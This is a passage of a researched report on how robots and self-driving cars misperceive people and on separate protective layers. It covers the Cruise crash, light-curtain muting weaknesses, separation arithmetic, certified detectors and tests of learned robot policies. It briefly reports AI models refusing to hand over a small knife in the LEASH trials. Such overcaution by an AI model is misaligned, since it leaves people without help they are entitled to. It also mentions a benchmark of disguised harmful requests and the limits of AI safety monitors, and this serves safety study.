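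Cruise also had remote assistants in Arizona, who could connect to a car after an incident. They connected within about five seconds, when the car was already pulling over. According to notes from Cruise's own interviews, one of them said that they could "see and hear the bumps". Quinn Emanuel could not interview these assistants, and Fortune (2024) reported that the investigation never established exactly what the team saw. The car's stop lasted a twentieth of a second, which was too short for anyone to intervene. Koopman argues that a car that has probably just hit a pedestrian should need a remote assistant's permission before it moves.

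### The recall and the penalties

In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 driving systems. It said in the recall notice that after some collisions a car might pull over when it should stay still, particularly if it had hit a pedestrian who was low on the ground. Cruise said its software update would have kept the car stationary in the San Francisco crash.

The official sanctions largely concerned what Cruise had told the authorities. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars, partly because the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the day after the crash. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before that day's meetings with officials, where staff played or tried to play the full video and waited for questions. Internet problems probably kept some officials from seeing all of it, and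 nobody from Cruise explained what they had missed. Journalists saw only a version that ended before the Cruise car hit the woman.

In January 2024, Cruise offered to pay $75,000 to settle a California Public Utilities Commission case that accused it of withholding information. A judge told Cruise to apply for formal approval. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) listed further investigations by the federal road-safety agency, the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Cruise also cut about a quarter of its workforce, and 11 employees involved in the briefings left.

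The technical record is public mainly because of the dispute over disclosure. Cruise hired Quinn Emanuel after the suspension and released the findings once they were complete. If the officials had seen the whole video on the first day, the public might never have learned that the software had recorded a side impact.

### How the two errors differ

Only Uber's car, in Tempe, mistook a person for something else in the ordinary sense. Its software kept detecting something where Herzberg was until the crash, but it never labelled her correctly and repeatedly discarded the evidence of where she was going. Cruise's software labelled the woman correctly for most of the time that mattered, but then lost her position and misclassified what had just happened because it was using the wrong one.

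The two crashes called for different remedies. Herzberg might have been saved by software that reliably recognised a person pushing a bicycle, or that kept her past positions when it changed her label. Neither change would have stopped the Cruise car from pulling over, because its software had the pedestrian's position wrong. That car needed sensors covering the area in front of and under its bumper, or a rule against moving after hitting something that might be a person. Such a rule would not have helped Herzberg, because the Uber car made all its errors before the impact.

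Both systems nevertheless gave too little weight to what they had computed a few seconds earlier. Koopman says the Cruise car behaved as if it had forgotten a pedestrian was nearby. A human driver who loses sight of someone in front of the car assumes the person is still there. Engineers can program a similar assumption by having the software store a person's last known position and account for where they could have moved since.

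The difficulty is again false alarms. Pedestrians disappear behind parked vans all the time, and a car that braked for each of them would hardly get down a city street. A false alarm is much less disruptive immediately after a collision. The Cruise car had already stopped, and staying there would have blocked a lane until someone looked underneath.

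## Safety rules that do not depend on recognising a person

A rule against moving after hitting something that might be a person would have kept the Cruise car still, even though its software had the woman's position wrong. Factory engineers have relied on such rules for decades. These engineers assume that a robot's task sensing will sometimes be wrong, and design the machine so that its errors do not hurt anyone.

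A machine operator at a fertiliser factory in Western Australia died after he accidentally set off a light sensor while inside the fence around a palletising robot. The arm moved and trapped him against the steel rollers of its pickup station. The state regulator's alert, WorkSafe WA's *Worker fatally injured by a robot palletiser* (2013), describes an accident much like the one the unnamed police official described in Goseong. It reports that the power was still on and that people could squeeze through a gap in the fence without activating any safety device. Closing the gap or isolating the power could have saved him without any change to the light sensor.

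The same approach can work for robots that use AI. A technical report from ISO/IEC (2024) distinguishes AI used in a safety function from conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment. In the second case, a separate circuit will still stop the arm when someone comes near, even if a neural network selects the wrong thing to lift.

### Letting a pallet through a light curtain

A light curtain across the opening where finished pallets leave would stop the robot for every pallet. Muting prevents this by suspending the curtain while goods pass through. Ordinary protective equipment responds to people and goods alike, but equipment with muting has to distinguish them by an object's length and by the order and timing in which it blocks a few extra sensors.

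One common layout has four sensors along the conveyor, two before the curtain (A and B) and two after it (C and D). A controller manual on ManualsLib describes the sequence:

1. The pallet blocks A and then B, which starts the muting.
2. As long as the pallet blocks both, it can pass through the curtain without stopping the machine.
3. The pallet has to reach C and D before it clears A and B, or the muting ends too soon.
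4. When the pallet blocks only D, the muting ends and the curtain protects the opening again.

A person is much shorter from front to back than a loaded pallet. If A and B are far enough apart, someone walking through clears A before reaching B, so the muting never starts and the curtain stops the robot.

Muting needs a time limit because a pallet jammed across the sensors would otherwise leave the opening unprotected until somebody noticed. Under rules reproduced in ABB's controller documentation, a wrong sequence or an expired time limit must prevent the machine from restarting by itself. Engineers can also check which way the load is moving or read a barcode on it, according to *Light curtain options for high efficiency pallet handling*. *Customizing Light Curtain Configuration* adds that a visible indicator must show when muting is active.

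### How a person can get in with the goods

During muting, the curtain does not respond to a person any more than to a pallet. IPESearch's *Safer alternatives to muting* (2026), which presents the views of the sensor maker Leuze, describes three weak points:

- **A narrow load.** A person can walk in beside a pallet that is half empty or much narrower than the conveyor. The muting standard, IEC 62046, limits the gap beside the goods to 200 millimetres, but Leuze says real gaps are often much larger.
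- **An empty pallet.** Muting sensors have trouble detecting mesh cages, so some plants let the pallet underneath trigger the muting. Anyone can then switch off the curtain by putting an empty pallet in front of it. The standard does not permit this.
- **A forklift.** At some stations, an arriving truck triggers the muting. Someone on foot may then walk in, believing that they have stopped the machine by breaking the beams.

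For narrow loads, two laser scanners can form a vertical field across the opening. Other sensors measure the load, and the system opens a window in the field just wide enough for it. A person walking alongside the load still interrupts the rest of the field.

To prevent people from using an empty pallet to mute the light curtain, engineers can replace the muting sensors with a signal from the conveyor's controller. The controller sends the signal when the goods are less than 200 millimetres from the curtain, and the goods must break the beams within four seconds. Putting down a pallet by hand doesn't produce this signal. The short distance also leaves no room for a person to enter ahead of the goods, although an arm would fit.

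At forklift stations, Leuze recommends not using muting. The machine stops whenever anything breaks the beams, and restarts automatically once floor sensors have registered the truck leaving in the expected order. Someone could still have walked in behind the truck and stayed. Leuze's *Electro-sensitive protective devices* says the safety function needs a restart interlock where a person can stand undetected behind a curtain, so an automatic restart would need some other check that the area is empty.

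Leuze sells alternatives to muting, so it has an interest in describing muting as risky, but anyone can check whether a gap is wider than 200 millimetres by measuring it.

### How far away a robot has to stop

Speed and separation monitoring replaces the fixed curtain with a minimum distance between the robot and anyone nearby. The robot must start to stop while there is still enough room for both of them to keep moving until it is still. In the industrial robot standards, the distance is essentially:

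separation = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + robot's stopping distance + intrusion allowance + measurement uncertainty.

The intrusion allowance covers how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. The measurement uncertainty covers errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres a second while the robot moves towards them at 1 metre a second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot then stops in 0.3 seconds, travelling another 0.15 metres.

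| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person walking | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| Robot moving before it brakes | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Robot braking | | 0.15 |
| Intrusion allowance | | 0.10 |
| Measurement uncertainty | | 0.10 |
| **Total** | | **1.09** |

The calculation requires the distance to the nearest unexpected object, but not knowledge of what the object is. The 1.09 metres applies equally to a person under a sheet of cardboard and a person in a high-visibility jacket, provided the sensor detects that something is there.

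The total depends on the assumed speed and the type of sensor. Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, use 1.6 metres a second for walking but 2 metres a second for moving arms and legs, and the higher speed would raise the total to 1.25 metres. Someone running at 3 metres a second would need 1.65 metres. The intrusion allowance of 0.1 metres also assumes that the sensor detects hands. If the sensor might miss an outstretched arm, designers commonly allow 0.85 metres, which raises the total at walking speed to 1.84 metres.

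The person and the robot both keep moving while the software processes a camera image, so each extra tenth of a second adds 26 centimetres to the required separation. LUIS Technology, a German maker of vehicle cameras, advertises a delay of under 120 milliseconds for one of its AI cameras. Adding 120 milliseconds to the reaction time in the example increases the separation to 1.40 metres. If the whole chain from image to braking command took half a second, the separation would have to be 2.13 metres.

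### What a reliability rating means

A safety function is the whole chain that protects someone, such as a light curtain, the controller that reads it and the brakes. Engineers rate it by how rarely it should fail in a way that leaves people unprotected. ISO 13849, the standard for safety-related control systems, uses performance levels from PL a (lowest) to PL e (highest). Another family of standards uses safety integrity levels, of which SIL 1 to SIL 3 apply to machinery.

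PL d and SIL 2 both correspond to a probability of dangerous failure between one in ten million and one in a million per hour. At the higher rate, a thousand machines running day and night would have about nine dangerous failures a year. Most would probably hurt nobody, because someone would also have to be in danger before the fault was found.

Engineers can calculate the probability that a safety device will fail dangerously because they know how often relays, chips and switches fail. They can reduce it by adding a backup channel and having the equipment test itself. Rockwell Automation lists a hand-detection camera with a PL d rating and a dangerous-failure probability of no more than 3.2 in a billion per hour. "Hand detection" normally means that the device can detect objects as small as a hand, not that it recognises hands.

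An equipment failure rate doesn't include cases where a working sensor misses a person. This matters little for a light curtain, because engineers can push a test rod through the beams to find the smallest object it detects. More complicated sensors need a separate assessment, so a standard described by BSI, the British standards body, also covers how reliably a sensor detects people, including outdoors. According to the standard, sensors in public places may also need to detect wheelchairs, walking sticks and infusion stands.

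### Why it is hard to rate a neural network

Kurzidem and colleagues, at a Fraunhofer institute in Munich, tried to develop a person detector that met the modest target of PL b. Their robot arm was meant to stop for people but keep working when a driverless transport vehicle passed, so the system had to tell the two apart. Three ceiling cameras covered the area.

The neural network missed 1,897 of the 7,532 people marked in the test images, or about 25%. The engineers had deliberately included difficult images, so it would probably do better on an ordinary working day. But it had trouble with things that happen often in factories, such as a worker bending to tie a shoe, people in unusual protective clothing, and a person carrying a box that hid most of their body. The man in Goseong was also carrying a box, according to the police official AP quoted.

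The engineers then calculated what would happen if the system checked nine images in a row and stopped the robot if any of them showed a person. If every image had an independent 25% chance of a miss, the chance of missing the person in all nine would be

0.2518⁹ ≈ 0.000004.

This is below their limit of 0.00001, but they point out that it holds only if the misses are independent. Consecutive images of a crouching worker look almost the same, so a network that misses the worker in the first image is likely to miss them in the next eight.

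The units do not match either. The limit is in dangerous failures per hour, whereas the result is a probability for each group of nine images. At 30 images a second, an hour contains 12,000 groups. Someone in view the whole time would go undetected for an entire group about once every 20 hours, even if the misses were independent. Most of these lapses would last a fraction of a second and do no harm, but the calculation does not show that the system meets its target.

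Checking nine images can take 0.3 seconds, which would increase the separation in the earlier example from 1.09 to 1.87 metres. It also causes more false alarms. If 1% of images of an empty area triggered a stop, nearly 9% of groups of nine would do so, again assuming errors are independent.

Nobody can write a complete specification of what a person looks like. Kurzidem and colleagues treat the training data as the specification, so gaps in the data become gaps in the detector. Testing alone is a slow way to fill them. To show with reasonable confidence that a detector fails less than once in a million hours, engineers would need about three million hours of representative operation without a failure, or more than 340 years with one machine. They might have to repeat this after retraining the network.

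*Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product* (Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson, 2026) attributes the problem partly to standards that require identical inputs to produce identical outputs. Engineers can make a trained network give the same answer every time it processes exactly the same image. The greater difficulty is that a camera almost never takes exactly the same image twice, and a small change can alter the answer. The two students' own system, which controlled who could enter a restricted area, reached 97% accuracy on a small group of people in one setting, far below the reliability of a rated safety function.

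Kurzidem and colleagues' most promising safeguard was a conventional program that detects motion without recognising people. They added it so that the robot could stop for a moving worker the network had missed, though the network and the program could both miss a worker who kept still.

### Which detectors had certificates by 2026

At least one camera that recognises people had a functional-safety certificate. In April 2025, the Czech company Invanta announced that its NeuraSafe sensor had reached SIL 1 (Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025)). The sensor can stop a machine, keep it from starting or sound an alarm when someone is in a danger zone. According to Brno Region, the sensor's neural network distinguishes people from material, so a production line need not stop when a forklift collects goods. SIL 1 is one level below SIL 2, which corresponds to PL d, and Invanta's announcement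 gives no figure for how many people the sensor misses.

The German construction industry's accident insurer certified LUIS Technology's Edge AI camera for construction machinery in March 2025, according to the company's *LUIS EDGE AI camera officially GS-certified*. The newer Safe Edge AI camera distinguishes people from other obstacles and warns the driver. A warning camera can help an attentive driver, but it doesn't stop a machine by itself. LUIS Technology's *The world's first safe AI camera* describes control over the vehicle's brakes as a future aim.

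Other certified or rated systems monitor a space without needing to recognise what enters it:

- Industrie Online's *SafetyEYE security camera system* describes an older camera system, suitable for uses up to PL d, that responds to objects entering zones the user has drawn. It needs at least 300 lux of light.
- The safeVisionary2 camera from the sensor maker SICK, which Robotics & Automation News (2023) covered at its launch, measures distances with light. It suits uses that require PL c and has a safety range of two metres.
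- Sensory Robotics' SR-1, certified by the testing company UL, also measures distances with light. It lets a robot run at full speed when nobody is near, then slows and stops it as someone approaches, according to Vision Systems Design's *Sensory Robotics Launches UL-Certified 3D Virtual Robot Safety System* (2026).
- Sonair's ADAR One uses ultrasound and has a SIL 2 and PL d certificate, as reported in New Equipment Digest's *Sonair's ADAR One Becomes First 3D Sensor Certified for Human-Robot Safety*.

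A certificate covers a device under stated conditions. The engineers who install the device still have to calculate the separation distance, cover the blind spots and make sure the robot can stop in time.

### What the standards and laws require

ISO published the new edition of its industrial robot standard, ISO 10218, in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot. Part 2 covers its installation, use and maintenance in a robot cell (ISO, 2025). Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025) calls the new edition the first major revision since 2011.

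The old edition of ISO 10218 generally required robots' safety functions to reach PL d with a two-channel design. The new edition no longer requires that design if the probability of dangerous failure is low enough, according to KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*. IDEC explains that the new edition also divides robots into two classes by mass, force and speed, and matches the required level of safety to the risk. Servo Dynamics' *Safer, Clearer, and More Explicit* says the old edition will be withdrawn in spring 2027.

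Kurzidem and colleagues found that the machinery standards apply the same requirements to AI as to other software but give little advice on how to do so. A more detailed specification for AI in safety functions, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. The comment period on the draft of its third part closed in April 2026, according to an ISO/IEC project page.

Humanoids need further rules because many of them fall over without power. ISO 25785-1 will cover industrial robots that must actively balance on legs or wheels. By mid-2026 it had reached the committee-draft stage. Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* says work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, so publication is unlikely before 2028. The requirements can change until the standard is published.

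The draft would not have applied to the humanoid that kicked a girl at the science museum in Xiangyang. ISO says the draft covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction of travel are solely under an operator's control.

China may set binding rules sooner. On 2 December 2026, its industry ministry announced a consultation on whether to start developing several mandatory standards for humanoid robots, including ones for mechanical and electrical safety, according to Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026). The consultation runs from 3 to 9 December, and the detailed requirements are still to come.

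The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to the workplace-safety agency EU-OSHA. A European Parliament summary lists six categories of product that an independent body must assess. Two of them concern safety functions that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". That phrase clearly covers a person detector that keeps learning in use, but it is less clear whether it covers a network that engineers train once and then leave unchanged. Nemko's *EU Machinery Regulation* states more broadly that any AI system performing a safety function needs independent assessment.

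The EU's AI Act would have added its own requirements for such systems, but amendments in 2026 removed machinery from the act's directly applicable high-risk rules. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the amendments' final approval in June. The European Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into the Machinery Regulation.

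Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, criticise this delay on behalf of European trade unions. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking fails to recognise a worker and leaves no record of why. Supporters of the change wanted to avoid making manufacturers follow two overlapping laws. In the meantime, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act, but Ståhl and Romani point out that a standard cannot create a protection that the law doesn't guarantee.

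### What these rules cost

Rules that treat everything as a possible person make robots stop for forklifts, pallets and swinging cables. They also increase the floor space a robot needs. An arm with a reach of one metre needs about 14 square metres if it has to keep 1.09 metres from people in every direction, and about 26 square metres if a slower camera raises the separation to 1.87 metres. Kurzidem and colleagues complain that fences, light barriers and low speeds restrict shared workspaces too much. In the Neuromeka trial, more than twice as much production time was lost under the simple distance rule as under the monitor designed to identify the robot and its tools.

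Excessive stops can also make a plant more dangerous by giving people a reason to bypass the protection. Leuze's *Muting in practice* (2026) says operators sometimes make "risky compromises" to keep production running. On the bagging line in West Yorkshire, somebody had disabled the safeguards.

But a robot can slow down before it has to stop. If the arm in the worked example slowed to 0.25 metres a second and braked just as hard, it would need only about 0.51 metres of separation. It could work at full speed while people were more than 1.09 metres away, continue slowly as they came closer, and stop only when they were about half a metre away.

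Recognition can further reduce the time lost to protective stops without anyone's safety depending on it. An AI camera could predict that a worker is about to walk past and have the robot move to the far side of its cell, so it seldom needs to stop. If the camera misses the worker, the robot still stops, and the plant loses a few seconds.

These rules work less well for robots that have to be close to people. A care robot that helps someone out of bed can't keep half a metre away from them, and a humanoid on a staircase may fall if it stops suddenly. Limits on force and weight still help, but a care robot also has to hold the right part of the right person, which a distance rule can't ensure.

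## Learned robot policies tested with people in the scene

A care robot has to touch people, and a kitchen robot has to work around whoever is cooking. Engineers can't program every movement in these settings in advance, so developers increasingly run such robots with vision-language-action models. In a typical factory cell, a light-beam sensor detects a box, a preset program moves the arm, and a gate or light curtain stops the arm if someone comes in. A vision-language-action model instead uses one network to find the workpiece and to detect a hand beside it.

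### How a learned policy chooses its movements

Roboticists call the part of a robot that turns sensor readings into movements its policy. To train a vision-language-action model as a policy, engineers mostly use demonstrations, which are recordings of a robot doing the task correctly. The network learns to reproduce the movement that went with each picture and instruction. It then works in a cycle:

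1. The cameras take pictures, and the network receives them together with an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate".
2. The network converts both into long lists of numbers. No number has to stand for "bowl" or "hand".
3. From these, it computes the next movement of the arm and gripper, or a short series of movements.
4. The robot carries them out, and the cycle starts again.

This cycle includes no protective sensing. The arm will go around a hand only if the network learned to do so in training, and the network had no example to learn from if nobody reached into the scene during the demonstrations. According to *CoFreeVLA* (2026), existing models typically rely on patterns in their training data or on separate planning software for safety.

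Planning a series of movements adds another danger. If the network plans one second ahead and the arm moves at half a metre a second, the arm can travel 50 centimetres before it responds to a new picture.

The lack of categories would also make accidents harder to investigate. Uber's software stored its labels for Elaine Herzberg, so investigators could see how it had classified her. A vision-language-action model could leave a record of images and movements but no labels, so investigators would have to infer from the gripper's movements what the model had treated a hand as.

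### Tests with simulated hands

Searches found no published trial that counted how often a physical robot run by a learned policy touches a person, with and without a safety filter. The closest large experiment was done in simulation. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained eight vision-language-action models on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations. In one group of tests, the robot arm had to do its task without hitting a simulated human hand holding an object.

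The hand stayed still in the easiest version and moved in the second. The third used objects and hand postures that were not in the training data. Each version had five tasks. The engineers ran each task ten times with each of three separately trained copies of a model, for a total of 150 trials per model in each version. Any safety violation ended the trial and counted as a failure. The table gives the percentage of successful trials for six of the models.

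| Model | Still hand | Moving hand | Unfamiliar hand and object |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.0 | 20.7 | 0.0 |
| π0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| UniVLA | 18.0 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 61.3 | 50.7 | 42.7 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 50.7 | 54.7 | 50.0 |
| π0.5 | 55.3 | 58.7 | 51.3 |

A failure in this table does not necessarily mean the arm hit the hand. In the hardest version, π0.5 succeeded in about half the trials and collided in 10%. In most of the rest, it presumably didn't finish the task. Cui and colleagues describe arms that stopped too cautiously, swung back and forth until time ran out, or got stuck in an awkward position.

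They also describe arms that gripped the wrong object firmly and without a collision, especially when several objects looked alike. This is the closest these tests come to a robot mistaking a person for a workpiece, but the example involves a bowl rather than a person's hand.

A collision in one trial out of ten would be unacceptable beside a real person, but the figure can't be converted into an injury rate. A simulated hand doesn't pull back, and the count does not distinguish a light brush from a crush. The engineers also placed a hand near the arm in every trial, but in a real kitchen nobody would be within reach during most of the arm's movements.

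For comparison, Cui and colleagues ran a conventional motion planner that received the exact position of everything in the scene. It had no collisions and succeeded in 87% of trials. Avoiding a hand is therefore largely solved once the robot has the hand's position, which a real robot has to get from its sensors.

### A cleaver and a real hand

*LEASH* (2026) reports tests on a physical robot, though general-purpose AI models controlled the arm. One task was to move a cleaver around a hand, and the other was to give a small knife to a person. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon never completed either task safely.

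Much of this was inaction. Many trials never reached the required movement, and in two of the cleaver trials the robot lifted its arm and then declined to continue. The two GPT models had rarely declined such tasks in simulation. The difference is unexplained, and it is a reason for caution about all the simulated results, because a model may behave differently when the images show a real room with a person in it.

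The tests also included LEASH, an added safety system that combines a written safety policy with three checks on the robot's actions. The robot still couldn't do either task with it. A robot is right to refuse to carry a cleaver past someone's hand, but one that won't hand over a small knife would be a poor kitchen assistant. *LEASH* also warns that long pre-trained skills, such as those from a vision-language-action model, make robots faster but harder to supervise.

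### What a safety filter does

Other engineers leave the policy as it is and correct its movements just before they reach the motors. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, built such a filter, called AEGIS, which engineers can add to an existing vision-language-action model. It uses control barrier functions, a mathematical method for keeping a moving system out of a forbidden region. In a simple case with a stationary hand, the rule could be:

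highest permitted speed towards the hand = k × (distance to the hand − safety margin).

If k is 2 per second and the margin is 10 centimetres, the arm may approach at up to 0.8 metres a second at a distance of 50 centimetres. The limit falls to 0.2 metres a second at 20 centimetres and to zero at 10 centimetres. If the policy commands 0.5 metres a second at 20 centimetres, the filter cuts the approach speed to 0.2 and leaves any sideways movement unchanged. The filter needs no information about the robot's task.

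Hu and colleagues report theoretical safety guarantees and better results than earlier methods on their own obstacle tests. But Cui and colleagues classify those tests as static scenes without close contact between people and robots, so the tests don't show what the filter would change when someone reaches in.

The guarantee also depends on the measured distance. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) reports average errors for ten recent general-purpose models estimating depth from images. The lowest was 31 centimetres, for OpenAI's Astra, and Gemini 4 Argon's was 93. Suppose a filter took its distances from such a model, and a hand was 20 centimetres from the gripper. If the model overestimated that distance by 31 centimetres, the filter would permit an approach at 0.82 metres a second, four times the correct limit. A filter needs a sensor that measures distance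 directly, and even that won't help if something blocks its view of the hand.

Some developers instead put the safety rules in the instructions for the language model that directs the robot. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) describes a test in which the model receives five rules once, at the start. One of them limits the robot to 30% of its top speed when a person is less than a metre away. Separate software checks whether the model follows the rules. Both get their distances from the same depth camera, which has no safety rating, so the test can show whether the model follows the rules at the reported distances, but not whether those distances are correct.

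### Safety questions and the ASIMOV benchmarks

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test whether AI models understand physical danger. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, describes the three parts of ASIMOV-2.0, which came out in 2025:

- ASIMOV-Injury presents a situation in words or pictures and tests whether the model understands the risk and how severe an injury could be.
- ASIMOV-Constraints gives the model limits for a particular robot body, such as how much force it may use, and tests whether the model respects them.
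- ASIMOV-Video shows a danger developing over time.

The injury part draws on hospital reports of real accidents. According to *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2*, the benchmark's website, the developers used generative AI to turn written accounts into realistic images and videos of a safe scene becoming unsafe.

Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* gives an example of such a question. Given a video of a child near an electrical outlet, a model identifies electric shock as the risk and 3.5 seconds into the video as the last moment when someone could step in.

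*ARC* reports that no major model kept its violation rate below 30% when it had to consider the robot's limits, physics and images together. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, all now more than a year old. Newer models do better on related tests. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model, which plans and supervises a robot's tasks, outperformed its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby.

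Answering a question about a dangerous video is easier than stopping a robot arm. The question prompts the model to look for danger, whereas a working robot has to detect it without a prompt, after hours without incident. The model then has to send a stop command early enough for the arm to brake.

### Judging contact from camera images

In *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, Wang, Xu and Huang (2026) tested three AI models on tasks closer to a robot's actual job. They simulated a four-legged robot sharing a home with a person and gave the models short clips, each made up of three moments. In the first task, the models had to decide whether the robot was moving safely, touching the furniture or walls, or touching the person. In the second, they had to predict a collision before it happened. Each task had 450 clips. One human expert judged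 all 900, using every camera view for 300 and only the views from the robot's arm and the person's head for the other 600. The expert's scores in the table come from the 300 clips judged with every view.

The scores below combine missed detections and false alarms across the three answers. A perfect score is 100, and random guessing would get about 33. Near misses are clips in which the robot and the person came close but did not touch.

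| Who judged the clips, using all camera views | Contact now | Collision about to happen | False alarms on near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.2 | 47.5 | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.2 | 48.9 | 70.0% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 46.3 | 40.8 | 34.0% |
| Human expert | 74.1 | 75.3 | 22.2% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which Google trained for robotics, raised far fewer false alarms than the other two models but was no better at recognising collisions. A test that counted only needless stops would have ranked it as the best monitor.

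Even a correct warning might have come too late. The clips of people about to be hit ended between 0.17 and 0.67 seconds before contact. The robot in the earlier separation example needed 0.4 seconds to react and stop, and a large AI model would also need time to process the clip.

To check that the errors did not come from artificial images, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 real recordings of a mobile robot among walking people. In 50 clips, it judged whether the robot and people were dangerously close, and it was right 52% of the time, about the same as chance. Newer models have replaced all three models tested, so the scores probably understate what the best current models can do. The clips are still a harder and more relevant test than asking whether an outlet is dangerous to a child.

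### The safety design around Gemini Robotics 2.5

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest vision-language-action model on 10 November 2026. In a pilot on Mercedes-Benz production lines, the model controlled a humanoid's arms and hands while a second model, from the Gemini Robotics ER series, tracked the work. The robot sorted car parts with 96% success, but 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that the company did not disclose the number of trials. The success rate also does not measure safety around people.

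When two models divide the work, the supervising one can intervene. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that in the previous generation, released in July, the supervising model, ER 2, could detect someone coming too close and call a function that safely stopped the robot. A new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tested whether such a supervisor refuses to trigger unsafe actions and asks a human for help when unsure.

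Hansen and Xu say that ER 2 stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work by itself once the area was clear. This is better evidence than a correct answer on a safety test because a robot actually stopped. But they don't say in their announcement how often they tried it or how far the robot moved before stopping. The automatic restart is also a concern because the model may classify the area as clear when someone is crouching out of sight behind a table.

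Google DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a set of hundreds of harmful requests disguised as normal ones, alongside Gemini Robotics 2.5. 凤凰网 reports that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for ER 2. Argon is a general-purpose model, so the higher score is not a result for Gemini Robotics 2.5. The test also covers people trying to misuse a robot, not how a robot responds when a hand appears beside a box.

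Google DeepMind presents its safeguards as layers, each with gaps that the others may cover. Some concern what the model understands, others the robot's physical behaviour and how people operate it. The company says its models are designed to stop work when a person enters the robot's area, but that this feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". By that description, it cannot replace a light curtain or a rated scanner.

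### The study of 126 humanoid events

Wen (2026), in *Toward Machine Risk Perception*, sorted 126 events involving humanoids and people into 12 types. Thirteen events (10.3%) were "perception-error motion", meaning that the robot moved wrongly after a sensing error. Wen didn't collect the events from injury records, so this percentage doesn't show how often robots hurt people because they misperceive them.

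The events came from 48 peer-reviewed publications, 15 public reports on industrial demonstrations and 63 online videos. The videos showed physical robots, but the publications may include simulations, and the published totals don't separate real events from simulated ones. Wen also doesn't say how many people were hurt. The paper later includes a simulation of a robot falling onto someone, but only to demonstrate a formula for estimating risk.

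Wen and a hired annotator classified the events. They agreed closely on the warning signs before each event, scoring 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But they could both have been wrong about the causes. In the paper's typical perception error, the robot's confidence collapses and the image worsens, and then the robot misclassifies a limb or tool. Online videos don't show a robot's confidence or labels, so for events taken from them, the annotators must have inferred the cause from how the robot moved.

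The 10.3% is therefore a share of a collection of published mishaps, not of accidents or injuries. People may be more likely to post videos of falls, the largest type at 14.3%, because they are striking. Some perception errors may also be counted under other headings, since Wen lists a blocked view among the typical causes of pinched hands at handovers. The study is useful as a list of what can go wrong with humanoids, but it can't fill the gap in the injury counts.

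### Better perception or a separate protective layer

Some roboticists expect better general perception to remove these errors. The best argument for this view is that a separate protective layer can only slow or stop a robot, and many useful jobs need more than that. To hand someone a knife, a robot has to distinguish the person's fingers from the handle, turn the blade away and release at the right moment. A rule that kept the robot a set distance from people would only prevent the handover.

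Perception has also improved quickly. In tests by Cui and colleagues, OpenVLA, released in 2024, never succeeded with unfamiliar hands, while π0.5, from 2025, succeeded about half the time after training on the same demonstrations. Adding external cameras raised GPT-5.5's score for recognising contact with a person from 61.5 to 72.6, so some of its errors came from limited camera views.

More training data may not be enough, though. When Cui and colleagues gave π0.5 ten times as many demonstrations per task, collisions with unfamiliar hands fell from 12.7% to 10.0%, a difference of about four collisions in 150 trials that could easily be chance. The required reliability is also far higher than any of these scores. A robot that avoided hands 99.5% of the time and encountered them 50 times a day would hit one about every four days.

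The argument for a separate layer is that a network can be wrong without any internal sign of a problem. If it mistakes a gloved hand for part of a bowl, it bases both its movement and its confidence in that movement on the mistake. GPT-5.5's answers on the real recordings are an example. For each clip, it also estimated how far away the person was and whether that distance was shrinking. Its answers agreed with these estimates in 49 of 50 clips, so software that checked its reasoning for contradictions would have found almost none, but its distance estimates correlated only weakly (0.24) with the measured distances.

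A network's confidence can sometimes warn of failure. Godwin found in tests that OpenVLA's confidence was useless for predicting failure at first, but became moderately informative after further training. A robot could slow down when its confidence is low, but this would not prevent confident errors, which are the most likely to send the arm ahead at full speed.

A separate protective layer helps more when it fails in different situations from the policy. Suppose people reach into a robot's workspace 1,000 times and the policy alone would hit them 100 times. A protective sensor that misses one entry in 100 would miss ten. If its misses are unrelated to the policy's errors, the robot would hit someone only about once. If both fail in the same situations, for example because they share a camera and a box hides the hand, it could hit someone as many as ten times. A laser scanner or pressure-sensitive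 skin on the arm fails for different reasons from a camera, so it would add more protection than a second neural network using the same images.

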